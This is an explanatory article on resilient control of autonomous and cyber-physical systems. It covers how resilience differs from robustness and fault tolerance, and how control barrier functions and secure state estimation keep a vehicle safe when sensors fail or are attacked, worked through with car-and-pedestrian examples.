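# Resilient control of autonomous systems: how machines change their behaviour under attack or fault without harming people

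## What resilience means in control theory, and how it differs from robustness and security

Resilient control is the part of control engineering that deals with what a machine should do once its measurements or moving parts have become untrustworthy, whereas most control theory is about making a machine follow its instructions accurately. For example, a distance sensor may have failed, a motor may have lost half its force, or an intruder on the network may be sending false commands. The machine usually has to give something up, such as speed, comfort or the job in hand, so that nobody gets hurt.

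Much of the early work on resilient control concerned power grids and chemical plants. Engineers group these with robots and automated vehicles as *cyber-physical systems*, meaning computers and networks that act on physical things. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of robot teams, reports that the number of papers in the IEEE database with "resilient" or "resilience" as a keyword rose from 150 in 2000 to over 2,200 in 2021. Papers on robustness, the older idea, rose from just under 5,000 to over 17,000 in the same period. Researchers have not settled how far resilience and robustness differ.

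### A car, a pedestrian and a safe set

Nearly every controlled machine contains a feedback loop. A sensor measures something, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator, such as a brake or a motor, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats, often many times a second.

Take an automated car approaching a pedestrian who is standing in the road. Two numbers describe the situation well enough: the distance *d* to the pedestrian and the speed *v*. Control engineers call such a set of numbers the *state*. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by *a* = 5 metres per second every second, and that half a second passes before they bite. The car then needs

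0.5*v* + *v*²/(2*a*)

metres to stop. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that comes to 5 + 10 = 15 metres. The *safe set* contains every state in which *d* is at least as long as the stopping distance. A car 20 metres away at 36 km/h is inside the set. At 12 metres it is outside, and braking alone can no longer prevent a collision.

A faulty sensor gives the controller a wrong estimate of the state. If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too far, a car 13 metres from the pedestrian calculates with 18 metres and drives on, although it has already left the safe set. A faulty actuator shrinks the safe set itself. If the brakes lose half their force, the stopping distance at 36 km/h grows to 5 + 20 = 25 metres, so the car at 20 metres is no longer safe, even though it has not moved and its sensor readings are still correct.

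Engineers call such an event a *fault* when a component stops working as designed and nobody intended it, and an *attack* when someone has deliberately changed a signal, a program or a part. The attacker may also be watching the defences and adapting to them.

### Withstanding a disturbance, or responding to it

The car's designers could prepare for weak brakes by making it always drive as if the brakes had only half their force. Its speed limit 15 metres from the pedestrian would then be 27 km/h, compared with 36 km/h for the ordinary car. If the brakes then weakened, the car would still stop in time without having to detect the fault. Alternatively, the designers could have the car drive at 36 km/h, monitor its brakes, and slow down as soon as they weaken.

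Driving slowly all the time is *robustness*: the ability to withstand a foreseen range of disturbances without changing behaviour in response. Monitoring and slowing down is *resilience*: the ability to detect a serious disruption, respond safely, and recover some or all function. Dan Work, Carlos Canudas de Wit and Bruno Sinopoli draw the line in roughly this place in the Road Map 2030. This is a research agenda of the IEEE Control Systems Society, which Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas (2023) edited as *Control for Societal-scale Challenges*. In their account a robust system withstands a disturbance without adapting, while a resilient one identifies the disturbance and responds to it. They divide the work into five phases, which look like this for the car with weak brakes:

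1. Design. Engineers install a way of measuring how hard the car is really braking, and write a control law for driving with weak brakes.
2. Detection. The car's computer compares the deceleration it commanded with the deceleration it got, and finds a gap.
3. Identification. It works out that the brakes have weakened. An icy road or a broken accelerometer would produce a similar gap and call for something else.
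4. Safety-preserving response. The car slows until its new, longer stopping distance fits the road ahead.
5. Recovery. The car switches to a spare brake circuit, or a mechanic repairs the old one, and normal speed returns.

Work, Canudas de Wit and Sinopoli also compare the drawbacks of robustness and resilience. Robust design reduces performance in normal operation. In the example, the vehicle drives 9 km/h slower near every pedestrian, on every trip, to guard against a fault that may never occur. Resilient design adds complexity because it needs a detector, extra control laws and a mechanism for switching between them, any of which can break or be attacked.

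The car example also shows that resilience depends on some robustness already being there. Suppose the brakes weaken when the car is 20 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 36 km/h, and the computer detects this at once. The car still needs 25 metres to stop, so unless it can steer around the pedestrian, it reaches them at about 18 km/h however well the computer responds. A resilient machine can only use the room it has left when the fault occurs, and that room comes from margins set beforehand.

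Prorok and colleagues call a team of robots robust if it keeps its organisation throughout a disturbance, and resilient if it reorganises. They caution against relying on robustness alone because of a known result about linear feedback loops, that reducing the error in one range of frequencies raises it in another. For example, a cruise control tuned hard against hills, which push slowly, handles some quicker disturbances worse. Designers can choose where this weakness lies, but an attacker can look for it. Prorok and colleagues also distinguish keeping a function *efficient*, the usual aim of robust design, from keeping it *in existence*. *Resilient Control* (2020) goes further and defines resilience as the ability to violate requirements, with a penalty that the design weighs against the control objective.

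### Where security fits

*Security* is the prevention of deliberate interference with a system's data, software or communications. In *Dynamic Games for Secure and Resilient Control System Design*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2019) call security and robustness "pre-event" properties, because engineers achieve both in advance by foreseeing the attack or the disturbance. Resilience is "post-event" because it applies when robustness and security have both failed. They argue that more prevention cannot rule out such failures, since perfect security would make a system unusable and perfect robustness would badly degrade its performance.

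Resilience acts "post-event", but the work of providing it starts earlier. *Control Challenges* (Zhu, 2020) divides resilience into planning, operation and recovery. During planning, for example, engineers buy a spare sensor. If a sensor fails during operation and they had planned for this, the system switches to the spare without losing performance. If something unforeseen happens, performance drops and recovery begins, using whatever resources the planners provided. The Road Map also makes design its first phase.

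One of Zhu's examples shows prevention and response inside a single controller. A group of mobile robots must stay in radio contact while a jammer cuts links between them. At each time step the planner chooses the robots' next positions by solving

max over positions, min over attacks, of λ₂,

where λ₂ is a number computed from the network that is positive when every robot can reach every other, directly or through its neighbours, and zero when the network has split. The inner minimum stands for the worst the jammer can do within an assumed limit, say cutting one link. As long as the jammer stays within that limit, the network holds as planned. If the jammer exceeds it, the network may fall apart, and the next round of planning has to mend the broken links while preparing for further attacks. The assumed limit therefore decides how much the plan handles beforehand and how much it leaves for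 repair. If the planner assumes too strong a jammer, good positions become hard to find. If it assumes too weak a one, the robots lose contact more often.

### The older definition from Idaho

The best-known definition comes from *Resilient Control Systems* (2009), published fourteen years before the Road Map. Rieger, Gertman and McQueen wrote it at Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, with infrastructure such as power and chemical plants in mind. They rejected one existing definition because it left out malicious actors and another because it covered only malicious actors. They defined a resilient control system as one that maintains "state awareness and an accepted level of operational normalcy" under disturbances, including unexpected and malicious ones.

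"State" here includes everything that affects control of the plant, from distance and speed to the condition of its computer security. In *Notional Examples and Benchmark Aspects of a Resilient Control System*, Rieger (2010) uses an invented incident to show how operators with plenty of data can still lose track of the state. A dispatcher sees that a circuit breaker in a substation has opened, although a sensor further down the line shows power still flowing. Moments later the breaker reads as closed again. The crew sent to look finds the fence lock missing and the door unlocked, though no door alarm had reached the control centre. Nothing else seems out of place, so they leave. A week later a city loses power while the control centre's screens still show no problem, and investigators find a foreign wireless device in the substation.

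The definition deliberately omits the word "recovery" because Rieger and colleagues regard recovery as already implied. They illustrate this with a surge tank, a vessel that sits between two chemical processes and evens out the flow. The level in the tank rises and falls while the outflow stays steady, and that steadiness is the recovery. Once the tank runs dry or overflows, swings in the inflow pass through to the next process. Resilience therefore has a limit, and an operator who is aware of the plant's state can act before the plant reaches it.

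Defining resilience as keeping an accepted level of normal operation works well for a power station. It is less clear whether a car with failed sensors meets that definition if it pulls over and stays there, because it has stopped doing its job. In the Road Map's phases, the car has made a safety-preserving response and is awaiting recovery, which seems a more useful description when people are nearby. Bagchi, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to that view in their survey, *Digital Guardians*. They define resilience as maintaining safety and critical functions, and they expect a full return to normal to be rare. They recommend that designers aim for recovery that is "just good enough" to keep the safety- or security-critical functions available.

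### Is this fault-tolerant control under a new name?

Engineers built machines that cope with broken parts long before they called them resilient. A *fault-tolerant* controller detects that a component has failed, identifies it, and adjusts its control law or switches to a spare. These steps cover most of the Road Map's phases, so it is fair to ask what the term "resilient" adds.

There is good evidence that resilient control is largely an extension of fault-tolerant control. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, observe that designs for resilient control have mostly updated existing fault-tolerant methods. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) takes a similar view from the security side. According to the survey, resilient control adds responses to security breaches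 but must still detect the problem, estimate the state and recalculate the commands, and everything depends on the detection. Some fault-tolerant designs also already allow for attacks. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes "Byzantine" fault-tolerant controllers, which treat arbitrary sensor failures as if an enemy had caused them and remain stable while a subset of the sensors sends false values.

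Attacks can be harder to detect than faults. A typical fault detector uses a mathematical model of the machine to predict each measurement, then subtracts the prediction from the real measurement to get the *residual*. When brakes weaken, the car slows less than the model predicts and the residual grows. An attacker, however, can deliberately keep the residual small. In the replay attack that Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker records genuine sensor readings and later feeds them back in place of the current ones. The approaching car's controller would then receive plausible readings of an empty road, recorded a minute earlier.

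Li and colleagues model an attacker who adds signals to the commands sent to the machine and to the measurements it sends back. They prove that this has the same effect on the loop as adding an unknown input to the reference signal, which is the target that the operator sets. The machine still responds to the altered commands exactly as its physics predicts, so a residual computed from the commands it receives and the motion that follows shows nothing unusual. Certain attacks therefore escape a standard fault detector because of how the detector is built, and a more sensitive threshold would not help. Li and colleagues propose sending combinations of residuals over the network instead of the raw commands and measurements, and they demonstrate the scheme on a Robotino, a small mobile robot.

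Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, illustrate the same difference with two devils described by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. The Augustinian devil is nature, which produces chance and disorder but keeps to rules. The Manichean devil cheats, hides and changes tactics to win. Ukraine's power grid has faced the second kind. Bagchi and colleagues recount that the country strengthened the grid considerably after a malware attack in 2015, and that at first it withstood the Russian invasion surprisingly well. The attacks of 2024 and 2025, which data on component failures could not have predicted, drew on what the attackers had learned from the earlier defences. They combined physical strikes with cyberattacks and left the grid with about a third of its pre-invasion generating capacity.

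Some authors also distinguish resilience from fault tolerance. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (Zhao, Rieger and Zhu, 2022) reserves fault tolerance for anticipated failures inside the system and resilience for unpredictable events from outside. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because every response to a surprise uses sensors, spare parts and software installed beforehand. A car with a single brake circuit cannot switch to a second one, whether or not its designers foresaw the leak. Without a list of faults, designers can still list the functions the car must never lose, such as the ability to stop, and provide more than one way of performing each. This changes how a design starts, though it is hardly a separate branch of theory. It also fits the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie's definition of resilience as dependability that persists when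 things change, which *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) cites.

Much of resilient control is fault-tolerant control under a new name. The two fields are nearly the same for machines that nobody attacks, but an adversary makes detection a different kind of problem.

### A model with two modes

Zhu and Başar argue that neither robustness nor resilience can be reduced to the other, and they illustrate the relation with a simple model in which a system is either working or failed. In each time step, a working system fails with probability *p* and a failed system recovers with probability *q*. Robust design lowers *p*, while resilient design raises *q*.

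In the long run the system enters the failed mode as often as it leaves it. If *F* is the share of time it spends failed, then (1 − *F*)*p* = *F**q*, and so

*F* = *p*/(*p* + *q*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.2, this gives 0.01/0.21, or 4.8% of the time. Halving the failure probability reduces this to 0.005/0.205, or 2.4%. Doubling the recovery probability instead gives 0.01/0.41, which is also 2.4%. These two changes always have the same effect because *F* depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*.

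Designers then choose between improving robustness and improving resilience by comparing their costs, and Zhu and Başar base their account of design on this trade-off. They call an event *inelastic* if designers should handle it through robustness and *elastic* if they should leave it to resilience. Many events could fit either category. Operators commonly design a power grid to survive the loss of any one component. Losing two at once is rarer and costs more to prepare for, so a designer may treat it as elastic unless the grid serves something important enough to justify the extra cost. Zhu and Başar also cite a study of infrastructure networks on a fixed budget. If the expected disaster is severe enough, the best plan is to build a minimal network and save the rest of the money for rebuilding. If it is mild, most of the money should go into a strong network at the start.

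All this is sensible for a network whose failures lose money or interrupt service. For a machine near people, the tie at 2.4% doesn't show what matters most, which is how long failures last. The results below for the same three systems over 10,000 steps also count the failures that last longer than five steps.

| | Original | Failure probability halved | Recovery probability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
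| Share of time failed | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Number of failures | 95 | 49 | 98 |
| Average length, in steps | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Failures longer than five steps | 31 | 16 | 8 |

The model is meant to show that robustness and resilience are distinct, but the two differ only when harm is counted. Measured by time alone, they are interchangeable. Some failures do damage at once, such as a sudden swerve into the next lane. For these, halving the failure probability (robustness) is twice as good as recovering faster (resilience), with 49 failures rather than 98. Other failures become dangerous only after a while, such as a camera that goes dark on an empty road. If the danger begins after five steps, faster recovery is twice as good, with 8 long failures rather than 16.

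The same omission undermines Zhu and Başar's remark that robustness becomes secondary in the ideal case where recovery is certain (*q* = 1), since the system always returns to normal. With *p* = 0.01, such a system still fails about 99 times in 10,000 steps, for one step each. A website can tolerate these failures, but if a vehicle hits a pedestrian during one of them, the system's recovery does not undo the injury.

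The model also does not distinguish a failed car parked at the kerb from a failed car travelling blind at 36 km/h, because both are in the failed mode. Zhu and Başar note that designers can add modes, give each mode its own physics and penalise the time spent in it. For the machines considered here, the most valuable addition would be a mode for "stopped and harmless", separate from "moving and out of control".

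### Measuring what a failure costs

Engineers often judge resilience from a graph of performance against time. The curve runs level, drops when the attack or fault strikes, and climbs back. Huang and colleagues read off the depth of the drop, the time to recovery and any loss that remains for good. Zhu uses the total performance loss after the event, which is the area between the normal level and the actual curve:

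*L* = ∫ (*P*₀ − *P*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *P*₀ is normal performance and *P*(*t*) is performance at time *t*. A smaller *L* means a more resilient system.

Suppose performance *P* is speed, and the cameras fail on two cars driving at 10 metres per second. One car stops for a minute until its cameras return, and loses about 600 metres of progress. The other drives blind for three seconds, covering 30 metres, before its cameras return. It loses no progress, so it scores as perfectly resilient, even if someone was standing in those 30 metres. *P* can stand for anything, but speed, output and connectivity are easy to measure and mostly do not reflect harm to bystanders.

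*An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) expresses requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time. It scores a system separately on *recoverability* (how soon it meets a requirement again after violating it) and *durability* (how long it then keeps meeting it), rather than combining the two into a single total. The method returns every strategy that no other strategy beats on both scores, and the engineer chooses among them. This works well for a requirement such as "stay within 10 cm of the lane centre", but not for "never strike a person", because a system cannot recover from violating it.

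Designers can account for harm in two ways. They can add a penalty for it to the performance loss, in which case a long enough delay will outweigh a small enough risk of injury. Or they can treat the safe set as a hard limit and minimise lost performance only among the responses that stay inside it. Control barrier functions, which determine the allowed commands from the current state, belong to the second approach.

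### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have a separate vocabulary for what a machine does after a fault, but they use it loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that many papers on automated driving use these terms without defining them, and that others contradict each other. Some authors call a system fail-operational if it maintains a minimal service after a failure, while others require full service. Stolte and colleagues define the terms by whether the system is still safe, whether it still performs its function, and how well.

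A *fail-safe* system ends its normal function and moves to a state that is safe to remain in. A *fail-degraded* system keeps operating safely, but below its normal performance. Examples are the "limp home" mode of combustion engines, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed, and the car that drops to 27 km/h because its brakes have weakened. A *fail-operational* system keeps operating safely with at least its specified performance. Stolte and colleagues add the term *fail-unsafe* for a system that cannot keep itself in a safe state. "Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, not free of all risk.

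Each label applies to a particular fault or combination of faults, not to the machine as a whole. A car may be fail-operational when one steering motor fails and fail-unsafe when both do. To call a whole system fail-operational, its makers would have to know every combination of faults that could occur in it, which Stolte and colleagues describe as "challenging to say the least".

The labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering in which two motors, A and B, turn the wheels together. Motor A develops a fault and shuts itself off, so it exerts no force. Taken alone, motor A has failed safe. If motor B can supply all the force that the specification requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to steer the vehicle safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B cannot supply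 even that much, the moving car lacks adequate steering, even though motor A failed safe.

Stopping a whole vehicle raises the same difficulty, because other road users have to adapt to a car that pulls over or halts in front of them. For this reason ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on the safety of automated driving, distinguishes the safe state from the *minimal risk condition*, the stopped state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. Other documents merge the two. Reaching this condition is meant to lower the risk of a crash, but Stolte and colleagues note that the remaining risk may still be too high to count as safe.

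## Keeping a vehicle from colliding when its sensors give false readings

Engineers use a *safety filter* to keep a car within its safe set, the states it may be in. The filter checks each command from the ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible to keep the car in the set. The best-known kind comes with a mathematical proof that the car will never leave the set, but the proof assumes that the measurements are right.

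### Deriving the filter

Take the car and the pedestrian again, with speed *v*, gap *d* and braking of at most *a* = 5 metres per second every second, but let the brakes bite at once, so that the half-second delay drops out. Define

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

*h* is the distance that would remain if the car braked as hard as it could now. The safe set contains every state with *h* ≥ 0. At 10 metres per second the car needs 10 metres to stop, so with a gap of 15 metres *h* is 5 metres.

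The function *h* is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, the car has some command available that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designer picks. In words, *h* may not fall faster than *γ* times its own value. With *γ* = 1 per second, a spare distance of 5 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and a spare distance of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. When nothing is left, it may not shrink at all. At worst *h* decays exponentially towards zero, and it never crosses. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general theorem, in which any increasing function of *h* that is zero at *h* = 0 can replace *γh*.

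For the car, let *u* be the commanded acceleration, negative when braking. The gap shrinks at the rate *v*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*), and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1).

At 10 metres per second with *γ* = 1, the condition allows a car with a 40-metre gap to accelerate at up to 10 metres per second squared. Most engines can't manage that, so the filter has no effect. At 20 metres the car may hold its speed but not increase it. At 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder, and at 10 metres it must brake at the full 5. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, so the filter always has an allowed command there.

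The filter then picks the allowed command nearest to the desired one by minimising (*u* − *u*_desired)² subject to the limit. With a single command, the answer is the smaller of the desired command and the limit. If the cruise control is set to hold 10 metres per second, the filter leaves its command unchanged when the gap is 20 metres and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared when the gap is 15 metres. With several commands and limits, the calculation is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

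Earlier versions of the theory required d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set. Under that condition, this car would have to brake fully at any distance, even with the pedestrian a kilometre away. Ames and colleagues explain that the newer condition is about as permissive as a safety condition can be, because any controller that keeps the system inside a closed and bounded safe set satisfies it for some choice of the increasing function.

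The method depends heavily on the choice of *h*. If *h* were the gap alone, its rate of change would be −*v*, which does not contain the brake command, so the filter could not use the condition to determine how hard to brake. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) illustrates this with an object heading for a wall. When the command is an acceleration, the paper applies the barrier condition twice, once to the distance and once to a combination of distance and speed. Brake limits add another difficulty. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), which worked out the method in detail, left open how to build barrier functions for such systems when the commands are bounded. The car avoids this problem because *v*²/(2*a*) already accounts for its hardest possible braking.

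### What a false reading does to the guarantee

Suppose the true gap is 15 metres and the distance sensor reads 40. The filter calculates *h* = 30 and lets the car hold its speed. The true *h* is 5 and falls by 10 metres every second, so the car leaves the safe set after half a second. If the correct reading returns after a full second, the gap is 5 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h with its brakes fully on. Until the correct reading returns, the filter's inequality holds for the measured state, which places the car 25 metres further back than it is. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees safety only if the measured state is correct.

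A false speed reading causes a similar problem. If the speedometer reads 5 metres per second when the car is travelling at 10, the filter allows 2.5 metres for stopping instead of 10. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, cite earlier work in which false speed measurements, acting through a vehicle's anti-lock brakes, could make the driver lose control.

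Ordinary sensor error is much easier to handle because it has a limit. If a sensor is accurate to within a metre, the designer can restore the guarantee by subtracting a metre from every reading. An attacker can add an error of any size. A car that treated every gap as 25 metres shorter than measured would avoid a collision under the false reading above, but it would have to drive much more slowly, and the attacker could then add 50 metres instead. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) therefore assumes a limit on the number of sensors the attacker controls and allows errors of any size.

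Designers can also keep some distance in reserve in case the first guarantee fails. Moon and colleagues set one boundary where the object should ideally stop and a failsafe boundary closer to the wall. Once the object crosses the first boundary, their constraint pushes back harder the nearer it gets to the second. They compare this with US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, whose pilot could no longer hold a safe altitude after engine failure but still landed on the Hudson River. For the car, the reserve would have to be real braking distance. Once *h* is below zero, the original condition requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver.

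### How many sensors it takes to correct a false one

*Secure state estimation* means working out a system's true state when an attacker controls some of its sensors. In Fawzi and colleagues' model, the state changes according to known linear equations, and each sensor measures a known combination of the state variables. The attacker controls at most *q* of the *p* sensors and can make them report any numbers. The estimator does not know which sensors the attacker controls, but the model assumes they stay the same throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because an attacker needs much longer to take over a sensor than the estimator needs to work out the state.

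If only two sensors measure the gap, and one reads 15 metres while the other reads 40, no calculation on those readings can show which is false. If a third sensor also reads 15, then the 40 is false, provided the attacker controls only one sensor.

The general argument compares any two different states. Some sensors would give different readings in the two states, and only those sensors can tell them apart. If there are just 2*q* of them, the attacker can take over *q* and make their readings fit the wrong state. Half of the useful sensors then support one state and half support the other, and the data would look exactly the same if the roles were reversed. With 2*q* + 1 useful sensors, at least *q* + 1 are sound, and they outnumber the false ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove that an estimator can correct *q* corrupted sensors exactly when

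|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*^(*T*−1)*z*)| > 2*q* for every *z* ≠ 0.

Here *z* is the difference between two states, the matrix *A* moves the state forward by one time step, *C* turns the state into readings, and *T* is the number of rounds of measurement. "Supp" is the set of sensors whose readings differ between the two states.

A system therefore needs three sensors to correct one corrupted sensor, five to correct two, and eleven to correct five. Almost all linear systems, in the mathematical sense of "almost all", reach this limit of just under half, but real machines are often exceptions. The limit for seven sensors is three, yet a car with three distance sensors and four speedometers can correct at most one false distance reading. This is because two states that differ only in the gap produce identical speedometer readings, so only the three distance sensors can tell them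 apart. The distance sensors do help to check the speed, because two successive gaps reveal it. Further rounds of measurement can raise the number of correctable sensors only until there are as many rounds as state variables, which here means two.

The best possible estimator searches for the smallest set of sensors that must be false for all the others to agree. Fawzi and colleagues note that this search is NP-hard, so it can become impractically slow as the number of sensors grows. They propose minimising the total disagreement between the readings and the estimate, rather than the number of sensors that disagree. A computer can do this quickly, but the method may correct fewer sensors. When every sensor measures the same gap once, the estimate with the smallest total disagreement is the median.

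### Three sensors and a pedestrian

The car travelling at 10 metres per second with a true gap of 15 metres might have three distance sensors that read 14, 15 and 40 metres. The 14 reflects ordinary error, and the 40 is false. Using the average, 23 metres, would let the car hold its speed or even accelerate slightly. The median is 15 metres, so the filter correctly brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.

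The table compares using the median reading with the more cautious rule of using the smallest. Braking is in metres per second squared. The cruise control is set to hold the vehicle's speed.

| Readings | Median | Braking | Minimum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 15, 40 (one false, too high) | 15 | 2.5 | 14 | 3 |
| 14, 40, 40 (two false, too high) | 40 | none | 14 | 3 |
| 2, 14, 15 (one false, too low) | 14 | 3 | 2 | 5 (full) |

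With two false high readings, the median fails and the car drives on towards the pedestrian. The minimum stays safe as long as one sensor is sound and does not read too high. Its drawback is that one false low reading forces an emergency stop, as the last row shows. There the pedestrian is unharmed because the car stops 5 metres short. On a motorway with nobody in front and a lorry close behind, the same false reading of 2 metres would also make the car brake fully, and the lorry could hit it. The minimum rule prevents an attacker from hiding an obstacle with one or two sensors, but it lets anyone who controls a single sensor stop the car.

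The choice between the two rules depends on an estimate of how many sensors an attacker could control. If at most *s* of *p* readings are false, the (*p* − *s*)-th smallest reading is never higher than the highest genuine reading. With three sensors, *s* = 1 gives the median and *s* = 2 gives the minimum. Protecting against false low readings as well requires *p* to be at least 2*s* + 1, the same redundancy limit as before.

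These counts assume that the attacker has to corrupt each sensor separately. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that extra sensors of the same type help against random faults but not against an attack aimed at that type. If one light source can dazzle three identical cameras, the cameras count as one sensor in these counts.

### Safe control when several states fit the data

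Fawzi and colleagues also show that if a controller can stabilise a system despite the attacked sensors, an estimator could recover the system's state from the same readings. Avoiding a collision requires less than recovering the state, since the minimum rule keeps the pedestrian safe even if the vehicle never determines whether the gap is 14 metres or 40.

Tan and colleagues generalise this method to linear systems. They assume an attacker who knows the true state, the system's equations and the defence, and who can set the readings of up to *s* sensors to any value. They call a state *plausible* if it agrees with at least *p* − *s* of the *p* sensors over the whole record of measurements. The filter must find one command that satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state. In the three-sensor example with *s* = 2, a state needs to agree with only one sensor, so gaps of 14, 15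 and 40 metres are all plausible. The shortest gap requires the hardest braking, so the method reduces to the minimum rule.

The number of plausible states depends on how redundant the sensors are. If the remaining sensors can still determine the state after any 2*s* sensors are removed, only the true state is plausible. If this is guaranteed when *s* sensors are removed but not when 2*s* are, there may be several plausible states, but only finitely many. With less redundancy, there can be infinitely many. Tan and colleagues call an attack *severe* when the sensors do not meet the 2*s* condition.

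Their 2024 paper proves that safety needs the full redundancy only for the quantities that affect the barrier function. Any *p* − 2*s* of the sensors must be able to determine those quantities, but the rest of the state may stay ambiguous. For instance, a car can remain safe when an attack makes its position on the map ambiguous, as long as the sensors still determine its speed and the gap ahead. This weaker requirement helps designers decide where to spend money on extra sensors.

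Listing every plausible state takes a lot of computing. If five sensors are false, the direct approach has to check 462 groups of six when there are eleven sensors in total, and 53,130 groups of twenty when there are 25. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, avoid listing the states. They split the system's motion into parts that evolve independently, and estimate each part from every sensor that can observe it. For each part, they keep the estimates that enough sensors support and take the worst one, then add up these worst estimates. The total may not correspond to any plausible state, but using it can only make the filter more cautious. They prove that once the system has collected enough measurements to begin, a state inside the safe set stays there.

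They tested the method in simulation on an unstable system with four state variables and eleven sensors, five of which gave false but consistent readings. Eleven sensors would be enough to correct for five false ones if each could observe every part of the motion, but only nine could observe any given part. As few as four of those nine may be sound, so a majority vote can pick the false reading. With the ordinary controller, the system left the safe region. The fast filter kept it inside, as did two slower filters that computed all the plausible states. The fast filter kept the system further from the boundary than the slower ones did and changed the desired commands more.

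Two assumptions limit how far this applies to a real car. The first is that working sensors have no noise. Under this assumption, readings of 14 and 15 metres conflict just as much as readings of 15 and 40. Tan and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work. The second is that some single command is safe in every plausible state. This is always true in the simulations, because each state variable has its own actuator. It is also true for a car approaching a pedestrian while every plausible state is inside the safe set, because braking is right in all of them. It can fail for a car between two crash barriers. If the car is close to the left barrier and drifting left in one plausible state, but close to the right barrier and drifting right in another, then steering away from one barrier means steering into the other.

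### Noise, nonlinear motion and a list of possible faults

Real vehicles have noisy sensors and nonlinear equations of motion. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems Under Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Li and Clark, 2025, *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*) presents a method that allows for both, but the designer must list the possible faults in advance. Each entry, called a fault pattern, is a set of sensors that might all go wrong together. The paper's example is a vehicle with two inertial sensors, a satellite receiver and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its three fault patterns are the first inertial sensor alone, the second inertial sensor alone, and the satellite receiver and lidar together. One of these patterns may occur, but the controller is not told which.

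The method runs one estimator for each fault pattern, and each estimator ignores the sensors in its own pattern, so one of them uses only sound data whichever fault has occurred. The filter looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all the estimates. Sometimes no such command exists, because a false reading has pulled the estimates too far apart. The method then compares each pair of strongly disagreeing estimates with a third, from an estimator that ignores the sensors in both patterns, and discards whichever of the pair lies too far from it. If the conflict remains, it drops the estimates that fit their own sensors' readings worst.

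The extra estimators need enough sensors to determine the state even after the sensors in any two patterns are removed. This is the 2*q* + 1 limit applied to patterns instead of single sensors. Grouping sensors into patterns also handles attacks that corrupt several at once, as long as the designer has anticipated them. However, the list of patterns can grow very long. *Resilient CPS*, a summary of this line of research starting with a 2020 conference paper, describes enumerating fault patterns as combinatorial. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) extends the approach to barrier functions represented by a neural network, which helps with systems too complex for a formula like the car's. It also proves safety for every pattern on the list.

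Because of the noise, Zhang and colleagues can prove safety only with some probability and for a limited time. In the simplest case, the chance of staying safe for a time *T* is at least

(1 − *ε*)(*h*₀/*ζ*)e^(−*ζT*),

where *h*₀ is the starting value of the barrier function (less an allowance for estimation error), *ζ* is its largest value in the safe set, and *ε* is the chance that the estimators miss their promised accuracy. With *h*₀ = 0.5, *ζ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, this guarantees an 18% chance of safety for one second and 7% for two. The real chance may be far higher, since the formula gives only a floor. But nobody should take the theorem as assurance for a whole journey.

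The simulation is more encouraging. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal just 0.1 units from the edge of the unsafe region while one of its two sensors for that direction read 2 units too high. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a standard fault detector, which looks for a large residual, identifies the bad sensor and recalculates the command. The standard detector identified the fault correctly, but only after the robot had entered the unsafe region. With the new method, the robot stayed safe and reached the goal. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the robot's heading measurement was free of noise and attack.

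### Detecting an attack and responding to it

The robot simulation shows how a system can detect an attack and still fail to respond safely. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of methods for automated driving, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between *reactive* and *proactive* methods. Reactive methods act once the vehicle has observed or reliably inferred what has gone wrong. Proactive methods keep a safe option open for each possibility while the vehicle is still uncertain. Zheng and colleagues find that engineers handle faults inside the vehicle mostly with reactive methods. These leave the vehicle unprotected until it detects that its sensor readings are false, and in the example above half a second was enough to take the car out of the safe set.

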